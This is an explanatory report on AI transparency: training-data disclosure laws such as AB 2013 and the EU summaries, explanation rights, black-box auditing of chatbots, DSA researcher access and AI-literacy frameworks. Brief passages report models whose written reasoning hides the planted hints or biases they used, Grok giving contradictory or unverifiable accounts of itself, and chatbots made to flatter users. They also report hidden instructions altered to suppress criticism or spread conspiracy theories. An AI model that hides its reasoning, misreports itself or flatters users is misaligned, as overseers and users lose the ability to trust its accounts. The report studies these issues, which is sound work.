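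The best scores went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, so readers can learn little from them about the chatbots most people use. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers push for disclosure because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. A consumer can do much less with a list of data sources. The researchers expected the EU's compulsory summaries to raise scores in 2026, but no 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December.

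### What the law requires

The EU's duty to publish a training summary took effect on 2 August 2025, and fines became possible a year later. California has a similar law, AB 2013, which since 1 January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary covers, among other things, where the datasets came from, when the developer collected them and whether they contain personal information. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing may get only a source and a range of dates to follow up.

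xAI sued to stop the law three days before it took effect. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution, as explained by Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the appeal court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force for now, but the refusal to suspend it does not settle whether it is constitutional.

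Neither law makes a company publish its data or its weights. On the European form, companies are asked to name private datasets from other companies only "if publicly known", and OpenAI named none. AB 2013 has no general exception for trade secrets, but a company can try to protect them by keeping its summary vague. It is not yet clear how vague a summary can be before a regulator objects.

EU data protection law gives people a stronger right when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what this means, in a case where a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. That company must explain which of the customer's personal data it used and how,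 according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) summarises the ruling as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the customer could not understand it.

The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender calculates a score as

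40 + 4 × years at current address − 15 × missed payments

and accepts anyone with at least 45. An applicant with two years at the address and one missed payment scores 33. The lender could explain that without the missed payment the score would have been 48, which is enough. The applicant can then check whether the payment really was late, and the lender has not had to publish its formula.

This kind of explanation also works for a model too complex for anyone to read, because the lender only has to change one input, run the model again and report what happens. This avoids part of the opacity that Burrell attributed to scale. But several different changes may each reverse the same decision, and the lender chooses which to mention. In the example, five years at the address would also have reversed the decision, but an applicant who hears only that has nothing to dispute.

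A company may still believe that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the company must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. An EU country also cannot have a general rule that trade secrets always take precedence.

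This helps someone who was refused a loan, but very few uses of AI involve a decision of that kind. A chatbot's wrong answer normally doesn't qualify, and neither does the order of posts in a feed.

### Whether explanations help users

Chatbots constantly give explanations, though no law requires them to. When someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, and the explanation may not describe how the program reached that answer. The explanation a lender gives a credit applicant is different because the lender can test it by rerunning the model.

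Earlier research had found that an explanation can make people trust an answer without making them better at judging it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people complete tasks with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve results further, but made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

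Language models have the same problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, which fits what Steyvers and colleagues found about longer explanations. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

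These experiments use set questions, and people may be more careful with a question about their own money or health. The difference between sources and explanations still makes sense, because a reader can open a source, whereas a fluent explanation is more of the same kind of text to believe. Contradictions also help, but no company would add them on purpose. A source is useful only if it exists and the reader looks at it, and the lawyer with the invented cases had not checked them.

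None of the documents described above helps users much in judging a single answer. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups want to know about AI, asks product teams to rank several kinds of transparency. These include explanations, the model's confidence and citations, which could all appear beside a reply, as well as training data and test results, which describe the model as a whole. Companies could disclose training data and test results well and leave users no better at spotting a false statement. A chatbot with excellent citations may also come from a company that discloses nothing about its data.

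### The case for secrecy

Providers give three main reasons for withholding information, the first being that competitors could copy their work. Google told the Index team that figures for the computing behind a model, combined with its size, design and a summary of its data, could show competitors how it works. xAI makes a similar argument about data in its lawsuit, where it describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Developers do spend a great deal on finding good data, and a rival who knew which sources had worked could skip the failed experiments.

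The second reason is security. Google warns of data poisoning, in which an attacker who knows where a developer gets its data can plant harmful material there. It also argues that technical details could help "bad actors" reverse-engineer a model. The third reason is ordinary business confidentiality, which covers details such as the total cost of a model. Anthropic's entry repeats the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators.

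IBM earned all 34 points for data, computing and other resources, and published an estimated cost of $10 million for one of its Granite models. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure is largely a choice. But IBM's model is small, and IBM is not competing to build the most capable chatbot, so OpenAI or Google might lose more by publishing as much.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold details than to withhold general descriptions. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, describe how they protect their weights from theft, which suggests that they see little danger in describing even their defences in general terms. A list of every website in the training data would be more useful to an attacker than a statement that the data included patents and news.

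Companies also have reasons for withholding information that they are less likely to put in a form. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from revealing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing known risks can also help an injured customer sue. Companies are sensible to keep quiet for these reasons, but the public has little reason to accept it, because disclosure is partly for the people who might sue.

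California argues that AB 2013 serves "an important governmental interest" in informing the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should be more lenient towards laws that make companies give accurate facts about their products, and that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI unduly. The argument is strongest for short factual answers, though it does not establish that users will read them.

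Companies can reasonably keep their exact data mix and training methods secret. The case for secrecy hardly applies to which of their products supply chats for training, since a competitor gains nothing from learning that OpenAI uses ChatGPT. In 2025, OpenAI did not disclose this for o3 in its entry in the voluntary Index. A year later, it named ChatGPT and Codex on the compulsory European form for GPT-5.2.

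## Testing a service from outside

Users can sometimes find out by experiment what a provider has not published. In a black-box test, a tester varies the inputs to a service, then records and compares the outputs. The Facebook users who discovered the News Feed filter had done this informally. A test that would convince a sceptic needs more planning but no special equipment.

### Two hundred pairs of questions

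Suppose a health charity suspects that a chatbot refuses questions about medicines more often when they contain spelling mistakes. The charity should decide to test only this before it starts, because if it makes twenty comparisons, it can expect about one of them to look like a real difference by chance.

The charity writes 200 questions and makes a second version of each with typical misspellings. It changes nothing else, because if the misspelt versions were also shorter, nobody could tell whether spelling or length made the difference. It sends all 400 on the same day from one type of account, alternating between the two versions, and opens a new chat each time with the memory feature off. It saves the exact wording, the time, the model name on the screen and the whole reply. Then somebody who doesn't know which version produced which reply marks each one as an answer or a refusal, using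 a rule the charity wrote beforehand.

Say the chatbot refuses 60 of the misspelt questions (30 percent) and 40 of the correct ones (20 percent). The difference is 10 points, but another 400 requests would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that captures the true difference in about 95 tests out of 100, is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

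Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests. The interval is about 2 to 18 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the true difference could be very small or nearly twice what the charity saw. With 50 requests of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would be about −7 to 27 points, and the charity could not rule out that the chatbot refuses misspelt questions less often.

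| Requests of each kind | 95% interval, in points | Chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −7 to 27 | About 21% |
| 200 | 2 to 18 | About 64% |
| 800 | 6 to 14 | Over 99% |

As the last column shows, a test that finds no difference may have missed one that exists. Even with 200 requests of each kind, the charity would miss a real difference of this size about a third of the time.

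The formula wastes information by treating the two sets of questions as unrelated, when every misspelt question has a correctly spelt partner. Suppose the chatbot refused both versions of 24 questions, only the misspelt version of 36 and only the correctly spelt version of 16. The difference is still 10 points, but the interval for paired data is narrower, at about 3 to 17 points.

Repeating test questions gives much less information than writing new ones. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five times each. In the chat window, two attempts at the same question had the same outcome, right or wrong, about 95 percent of the time. If refusals are equally consistent, asking 40 questions five times each takes 200 requests but gives only about as much information as asking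 45 different questions once. Repeats are still useful for checking whether a strange reply was a fluke.

The charity would know that the chatbot treats misspelt questions differently, but not why. The refusals might come from the model, from the provider's hidden instructions or from a separate filter. The charity would still have enough evidence to complain, and the provider can look for the cause.

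### Faults that users found

Twitter used to crop large photographs automatically so that all the previews in a feed were the same size. In September 2020 a user noticed while posting pictures that the crops seemed to favour white faces, and others began testing the program. In one test, people put Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama in the same long image and then swapped their positions. The preview showed McConnell both times, so the program was not simply choosing the face at the top.

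Twitter apologised, and on 1 October 2020 it explained that its cropping program looked for the part of a picture most likely to draw the eye. It removed automatic cropping in May 2021, largely because of the publicity, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). Users were right that the program was biased, but their examples exaggerated the bias because people share striking results and forget dull ones. Twitter's own test on many more photographs found a 4-percentage-point departure from equal treatment, favouring white people over Black people.

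*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) gives its name to testing in which people come across a fault while using a product and investigate it together. These users find failures that experts overlook, especially ones that appear only in particular circumstances. Chatbots are harder for them to test thoroughly than an image-cropping tool. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) points out that no fixed group of people can try everything a user might type, and that testers of generative systems often bear the burden of inventing harmful requests themselves.

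An organised audit can have many people follow the same procedure from their ordinary accounts. In September 2025 the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union to test Instacart, an American grocery service that sold AI software for experimenting with prices. In each test, volunteers put the same items from the same shop in their baskets at the same time and took screenshots. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74 percent of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington had five prices, ranging from $3.99 to $4.79.

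Of the 437 people who sent in prices, only 193 provided usable evidence. Some of the others had chosen the wrong size of cereal box or left items out of their screenshots. Among the usable submissions, the researchers found no meaningful link between prices and a shopper's age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. This fits the company's explanation that it assigned prices at random, though a sample of that size could miss a small effect. The report's most quotable figure, a possible cost of about $1,200 a year for a family, is weaker because it assumes that the same household always gets the most expensive basket.

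Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The company had run them since 2023, and its marketing had told retailers that shoppers did not know they were in an experiment. A shopper could not have discovered the tests alone, because each shopper saw only one price.

### Audits of chatbots and feeds

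Public broadcasters ran the largest recent test of chatbots on news. Journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concludes that the assistants misrepresented news in every language tested. Forty-five percent of answers had at least one significant issue, most often missing or misleading sources, and 20 percent had major factual errors.

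Gemini accounts for much of that headline figure, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent. The broadcasters, which compete with chatbots for audiences, decided what counted as significant, but they know what their own reports contained, which most users don't. The answers date from mid-2025, so the percentages no longer describe the current products. The BBC had already run a similar test, and its comparison of the two rounds showed the share of answers with significant issues falling from 51 to 37 percent.

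To learn what people really ask, which prepared questions cannot show, researchers can use data donation, in which users download their records from a service and hand over a copy. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a collection of 138,231 conversations from 300 people, gathered between July 2025 and January 2026. Each donor received $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and small sums for other files. The donors averaged about 460 conversations each, some dating back to December 2022, so their records can show how a person's use changes over the years. WildChat, a much larger public collection, has fewer than two conversations per user, which is too few to show this.

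Donors choose which conversations to share, which matters most when the conversations are intimate. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) audits companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, partly through 553 transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. After the researchers removed very short conversations and role-play unconnected with the user's real life, 145 were left. These can show that a companion responds badly to a vulnerable person, but not how often that happens across the service. The researchers therefore added 386 transcripts from a controlled study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot weekly for four weeks. Donated conversations can also identify the donor or somebody else who never agreed to take part.

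Social feeds need a different method because the user hardly types anything. Researchers create simulated users, often called sock puppets, that watch videos according to a script. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, these accounts recorded 7,095 items, including 1,346 advertisements. Scripted accounts let researchers control the inputs easily, but a platform may treat them differently from ordinary users. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) acknowledges that TikTok may show new accounts a wider mix of videos while it works out what they like.

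### How a careful test can mislead

Researchers usually test chatbots through the programming interface, which is quicker than typing into a chat window. To check whether the results also hold in the chat window, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions to seven systems through both routes from March to May 2026. They sent all copies of a question within seconds of each other, so that an update in between could not explain a difference. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points lower in the chat window, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower there on one reasoning test. Rankings also changed between the routes. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant on a test for social bias through the programming interface but lost to it in the chat window.

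The accuracy gap barely changed when the researchers added publicly circulated versions of the providers' hidden instructions. They could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, so they don't know what caused the gap. They also tested ChatGPT through business accounts, and consumers may get different results again. The safest course for a tester is to use the product in the same form as the people concerned.

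Even then, one account may not represent another. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste identical prompts into their own accounts. Tesla appeared in 93 percent of the company recommendations the researchers requested through the programming interface, but in 35 percent of those from users' own accounts. The researchers attribute such differences to personalisation, because the services draw on a user's memories or search history. Some of the gap may have had other causes, since the later comparison found differences between the two routes even with personalisation off. A charity that tests from clean accounts learns what a new user would see, which may differ from what a regular user sees.

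Providers also change services without announcing it. In February 2025 an xAI employee altered Grok's hidden instructions, telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that the company reversed the change after users pointed it out. Users could spot it because xAI publishes those instructions. With most chatbots, a tester who sent the correct spellings on Monday and the misspelt ones on Friday might mistake the effect of an update for the effect of the spelling. Alternating the two versions guards against this, but the result still applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test.

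Finally, a company's terms may forbid the test. Many platforms restrict automated use, and both the chat-window comparison and the TikTok study of polarising topics acknowledge this risk. A provider could close the accounts in the middle of an audit or threaten legal action. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions in three hours to avoid burdening the services, but this did not remove the risk of breaching the terms. Volunteers who type questions by hand avoid the ban on automation, but they are slower and make more mistakes.

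### Asking the chatbot about itself

A chatbot's explanations of how it works can be unreliable. In August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok's account, and when users asked Grok why, it gave at least three contradictory explanations, according to Gizmodo. A chatbot normally has no record of its owner's decisions about it unless the software supplies one, but it can still generate a plausible reason.

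A chatbot's plausible explanation of its own behaviour is sometimes correct. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up racial conspiracy theories in unrelated conversations. Its replies to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci attributed this to somebody changing its instructions, and included the purported new text. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust this explanation. xAI then confirmed an unauthorised change to the instructions, so the explanation was at least partly right, but nobody could have known that from Grok's replies.

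A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers planted a hint about the answer in a question. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases. In other studies, researchers biased a model towards an answer, and its explanation usually gave a plausible argument for that answer without mentioning the bias. Psychologists showed in the 1970s that people, too, confidently gave reasons for choices that had other causes.

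Some evidence suggests that models can sometimes describe themselves accurately. Researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which researchers inserted the pattern for a particular concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. In some circumstances the models answered accurately. The researchers could check the answers because they had inserted the concept themselves. Users cannot check a chatbot's answers this way, so these results give them little reason to trust its account of itself in an ordinary chat.

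Users can test a chatbot better by asking it about themselves, because they know the right answers. They can paste in a few of their old messages and ask what these suggest about the writer's age, job or home town. This is worth trying because people are poor at guessing what a model can work out. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which personal details a language model could infer from them. Participants did only a little better than chance. When they rewrote a text to hide the detail, they succeeded 28 percent of the time. The texts were artificial comments, and real chats probably reveal more than one detail at once.

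### What researchers can demand under European law

Outsiders can do more when a company has to give them data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers who study "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections, request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can apply directly to a company for data that is already public, or ask a national regulator to vet them for access to data that is not.

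The public-data route has worked unevenly. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used one simulated user on TikTok and another on Instagram to record more than 4,000 recommended posts around the German and American elections. They then looked for the same posts through the companies' official research tools and could get about 75 percent of the TikTok posts and 50 percent of the Instagram ones.

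At the time, Meta's tool gave full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded half of the Instagram posts. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would have excluded about 2.5 percent. On TikTok, only 77 percent of the posts were still online by early March 2025, so most of the missing ones had probably disappeared from the app as well. Only 54 percent of the political posts remained, compared with 79 percent of the others, so a researcher who starts after an election will not see everything voters saw.

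The tools also left out most of the information that accompanies a post, apparently including signs that the platform had demoted it or detected AI-generated content. The European Commission has fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers enough access, and has preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of the same duty.

The route to private data is newer. Regulators began assessing researchers' applications for access on 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 they had received 49, mostly about social media, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some of the applications concern AI features.

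Chatbots are only now coming under these rules. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first generative AI service on the list, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's deadline to comply is the end of December according to PPC Land (2026), but January 2027 according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The public-data route may be of little use for chatbots, which have few public posts to study. Vetted researchers could ask for more, such as records of how often particular safeguards fail, but they would first have to show a regulator why they need them.

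### Whether trusted testers are enough

The Instacart audit helped shoppers who never heard of it. When a company can correct a fault for everybody, a few hundred volunteers or a small team of researchers can act on the public's behalf, and nobody else needs to understand the statistics. This is the strongest case for relying on testers in much the way people rely on medicines regulators.

Outside testing works less well when testers produce only a report. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish risk assessments and outside audits each year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built a tool that lets an AI assistant search the documents and cite the relevant pages. That should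 help journalists who check the cited pages. Platforms also pay their own DSA auditors, so the audits are unlikely to win over people who already distrust the industry.

Professional testers also need the public because they look for faults that somebody has already thought of, while users can notice others. A person posting ordinary pictures, for example, noticed the fault in Twitter's cropping. An audit programme without an easy way for users to report oddities would lose its best source of questions.

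Testers also cannot check every reply. The EBU's results may help readers judge how much to trust AI news summaries in general, but readers still have to open the original news reports to find out whether a particular summary is bad.

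## Teaching AI literacy: content, methods and who provides it

Nobody can check every AI reply on the public's behalf, so users have to do some of the checking themselves, and someone has to teach them how. Schools, governments, charities and AI companies all offer lessons, but they differ over how much time to spend on using the tools and how much on the companies behind them.

### What three frameworks cover

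Teachers can start from a framework that lists what learners should know and be able to do. Long and Magerko's framework groups 17 competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how they perceive it. Nine competencies concern how AI works, and only one covers ethics, including privacy, jobs, misinformation, bias and accountability. A learner could master almost the whole list without learning that a few companies run most of the services.

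UNESCO, the UN education agency, published an AI competency framework for school students in 2024. Its 12 competencies cover four topics (a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and system design), each at three levels (understanding, applying and creating). Students begin by learning that people direct AI and that its creators' decisions affect everyone else. The framework includes data privacy under safe and responsible use. These lessons come closer to addressing who is in charge, but a student can know that people make AI without knowing which company runs a particular app or how long it keeps their chats.

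The newest of the three is the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), a non-binding framework for primary and secondary schools. The draft of May 2025 had 22 competences, according to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority. More than 2,000 people commented on it, and the final version of June 2026 has 19 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with a classroom activity for each.

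The competences are based on 17 statements of what pupils should know, which also appear in the German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026). Among these are that training data can include what users post and what systems record about them, sometimes without consent, that AI systems can collect data while people use them, and that some algorithms are difficult or impossible to explain. None of the 17 statements concerns who owns the services.

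The competences themselves go a little further. At the advanced level, pupils analyse how companies and institutions build AI "to serve particular interests". Another activity, a good lesson about commercial motives, has them study screenshots of chatbots for features that may keep people coming back, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies. A teacher could also have pupils trace a summary button back to its suppliers, but would have to write that lesson.

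| Framework | Size | Data use | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Magerko, 2020 | 17 competencies | Three on data, mainly as the material that models learn from | No competency of its own |
| UNESCO, for students, 2024 | 12 competencies | Privacy, under safe use | The decisions and responsibilities of AI's creators |
| OECD and European Union, 2026 | 19 competences | Collection during use, and training without consent | Company interests, at the advanced level |

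What schools teach may depend more on a test. PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, will cover "Media & AI Literacy" for the first time in 2029, according to AI Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The framework contributes to that assessment, but its 19 competences are not a syllabus for it, because the assessment has a broader plan that covers media generally. Governments care about their PISA rankings, and schools tend to make time for whatever an important test includes. A question about spotting a false claim is easy to mark, but a question about who profits from a service is harder to write in a way that works equally well in dozens of countries.

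Some of the framework's claims about what AI lacks are also too strong. Pupils at the basic level learn that AI is a tool without "authentic context or understanding" and, in one of the knowledge statements, that it can only simulate critical thinking and originality. These claims are meant to teach children that a chatbot is not a friend, which is a sensible aim. The framework cites a survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity, in which 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions. But Lin's list of misconceptions includes the belief that a language model understands nothing. A pupil taught that AI cannot reason may stop trusting the teacher the first time a chatbot gets all the maths homework right.

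Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the word "AI" has no single, clearly bounded meaning, so a claim about one system often does not hold for another. They add that talking about AI as one powerful thing benefits the companies that sell it. The school framework partly avoids this problem by separating generative AI, such as chatbots, from predictive AI, such as spam filters and recommendations. That distinction is worth teaching early, because advice to "check AI's sources" doesn't help somebody looking at a social feed.

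### A lesson with cats and dogs

Pupils can learn how training works by training a model themselves. In 2019 Blakeley Payne of the MIT Media Lab published a course for American middle schools that includes a well-known lesson of this kind. The lesson uses Teachable Machine, a free Google website where anyone can train a small image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The numbers in the version below are invented.

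The teacher gives each group a folder with 60 photographs of cats and 12 of dogs. The cats are of many breeds and colours, while nearly all the dogs are brown Labradors on grass. Without mentioning these differences, the teacher asks the pupils to create two categories on the website, add the photographs and start the training.

Training takes less than a minute on a school laptop because the pupils' examples train only a small final part of the model. The rest is a network that turns any picture into a list of numbers, which Google trained earlier on a very large number of photographs. The final part converts those numbers into two percentages, one for "cat" and one for "dog".

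The pupils then try 40 new photographs, half of them cats and half dogs, and write down every result. The program recognises 19 of the 20 cats but only 11 of the 20 dogs. It labels a white poodle a cat, with 90 percent confidence. The teacher asks for one overall score, which the class can work out as

overall accuracy = share of cats × accuracy on cats + share of dogs × accuracy on dogs

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 75 percent. If the test had contained five cats for every dog, like the training folder, the same program would have scored 88 percent. It would have done just as badly on dogs, but they would have made up a smaller share of the average.

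Next, the pupils spread out the training photographs and look for the cause. Most will notice that there are too few dogs. The teacher lets them add 48 more pictures of brown Labradors, which makes the numbers equal, and they train the program again. It now recognises 12 dogs, but a difference of one dog could be luck, so the extra pictures haven't clearly helped. The pupils then replace those 48 pictures with poodles, terriers and greyhounds, and the score rises to 18. By changing one thing at a time, they have found that variety mattered more than quantity.

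Much of this is also true of a commercial chatbot. Its behaviour comes from examples that people chose, and a high average score can hide poor results for a particular group. A pupil who has watched the program label a poodle as a cat with 90 percent confidence also has a reason to distrust a chatbot's confident tone.

But the lesson works because pupils can see and change nearly everything, which chatbot users cannot do. Chatbot users cannot look through the training data, and they often don't know the right answer, whereas every child in the lesson can recognise a poodle. Even in this lesson, pupils have to take Google's original network on trust, which is worth pointing out to them.

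The lesson can also leave pupils thinking that AI goes wrong because it lacks examples, and that more data will fix it. But more user ratings would not have prevented the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Other faults come from hidden instructions or separate filters, which the classifier does not have.

The pupils also learn nothing about what companies do with data. Teachable Machine normally trains the model in the browser, so the photographs stay on the pupil's computer unless someone saves the project online, whereas a chatbot sends everything to its provider. A second lesson could start from that difference.

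In one classroom activity listed under the new framework's 19 competences, a pupil plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules, and the class watches what happens when a picture fits none of them. In another, groups decide what data they would collect to train a recycling machine. None of the listed activities has pupils train an image classifier, though the robot activity comes closest. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026), the project's own announcement, presents offline activities as a way to teach the concepts without AI tools. They are cheap and suit young children, but pupils have to take the teacher's word that skewed data causes errors.

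Either approach needs a teacher who can answer students' follow-up questions. The framework cites a 2024 OECD survey in which only about one in three teachers used AI and three in four said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. Nearly 40 percent had received some training on the subject.

### The European duty to train staff

European law gives some adults a claim to AI training through their work. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied to providers of AI systems and to "deployers", those who use the systems professionally. The original wording, which the German data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, required them to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

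The amending regulation, whose short title is *Digital Omnibus on AI*, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), calls this a relaxation because the law no longer requires a particular outcome.

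The EU says it made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies in particular. In return, the European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the change as pragmatic and notes that the duty could have disappeared. AI Campus offers free courses that help employers comply, so it had a reason to want the duty to survive.

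The old duty was less strict than it sounded. The Act never defined "sufficient", so a five-person company that used a chatbot to write adverts could not know when it had done enough. The new wording removes that problem, but it also removes the only reference in Article 4 to what employees end up knowing. A company might now comply by showing staff a short video that leaves them no better at noticing a wrong answer. The think tank interface, however, interprets the amended article as still requiring organisations to choose measures that fit their own staff and systems, and to have reasons for the choice. On that reading, a hospital would struggle to justify showing the same video to its radiologists and its press office.

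Neither version extends to the general public. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". This exemption mostly protects people, since few would want a legal duty to study before using a chatbot at home. But it also means that no company has to teach them. OpenAI must support the AI literacy of its own staff but not of its customers, because they are not operating ChatGPT on its behalf. A bank must support the AI literacy of employees who use its credit-scoring system, and should consider loan applicants when deciding what those employees need to learn, but it does not have to teach the applicants.

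In March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 569 to 45 for a text under which the Commission and member states would also support AI literacy in "the wider population", according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final article has them support companies' efforts instead. A recital in the original Act mentions public awareness (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), but recitals explain a law and do not create duties.

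### Who provides the courses

The training available to people outside school and work depends on the country and on who is willing to pay. In Britain, the government announced "free AI training for all" on 28 January 2026, aiming to reach 10 million workers by 2030. Its website, the AI Skills Hub, lists hundreds of courses and displays 14 free "Foundation" courses most prominently. *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 14 came from large American organisations and taught people to use those organisations' platforms.

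In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 made AI education in schools a national policy. Tadimalla, Cary and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive AI Literacy*, object that the order treats AI literacy as a means to a skilled workforce and national competitiveness. That describes the order's opening fairly, but the order also directs government agencies to develop teaching materials on critical thinking in partnership with AI companies and others.

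Company money has since become important in American education. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years. Tadimalla and colleagues also mention a $4 billion pledge from Microsoft for AI education, and a partnership that puts OpenAI's technology into Canvas, which many schools and universities use to manage coursework.

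Some courses do not depend on AI developers. The University of Helsinki built *Elements of AI*, a free online course, with a Finnish technology company. In 2019 the university set out to use it to teach the basics of AI to 1 percent of EU citizens. The Scottish government worked with the charity We and AI on *Living with AI*, a free course written for the average reading age in Scotland. Tania Duarte, who founded We and AI, describes both courses in an essay she wrote with Ismael Kherroubi Garcia.

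| Programme | Who pays | Who makes the lessons | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK "Foundation" courses | Government runs the website, and the courses are free | Large American organisations | Workers |
| National Academy for AI Instruction | Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | A teachers' union, with the companies | American teachers |
| AI Campus | Partly the German government | A German education project and its partners | Students and employees |
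| *Elements of AI* | Mainly Finnish sponsors and public money | A university and a technology company | Anyone |
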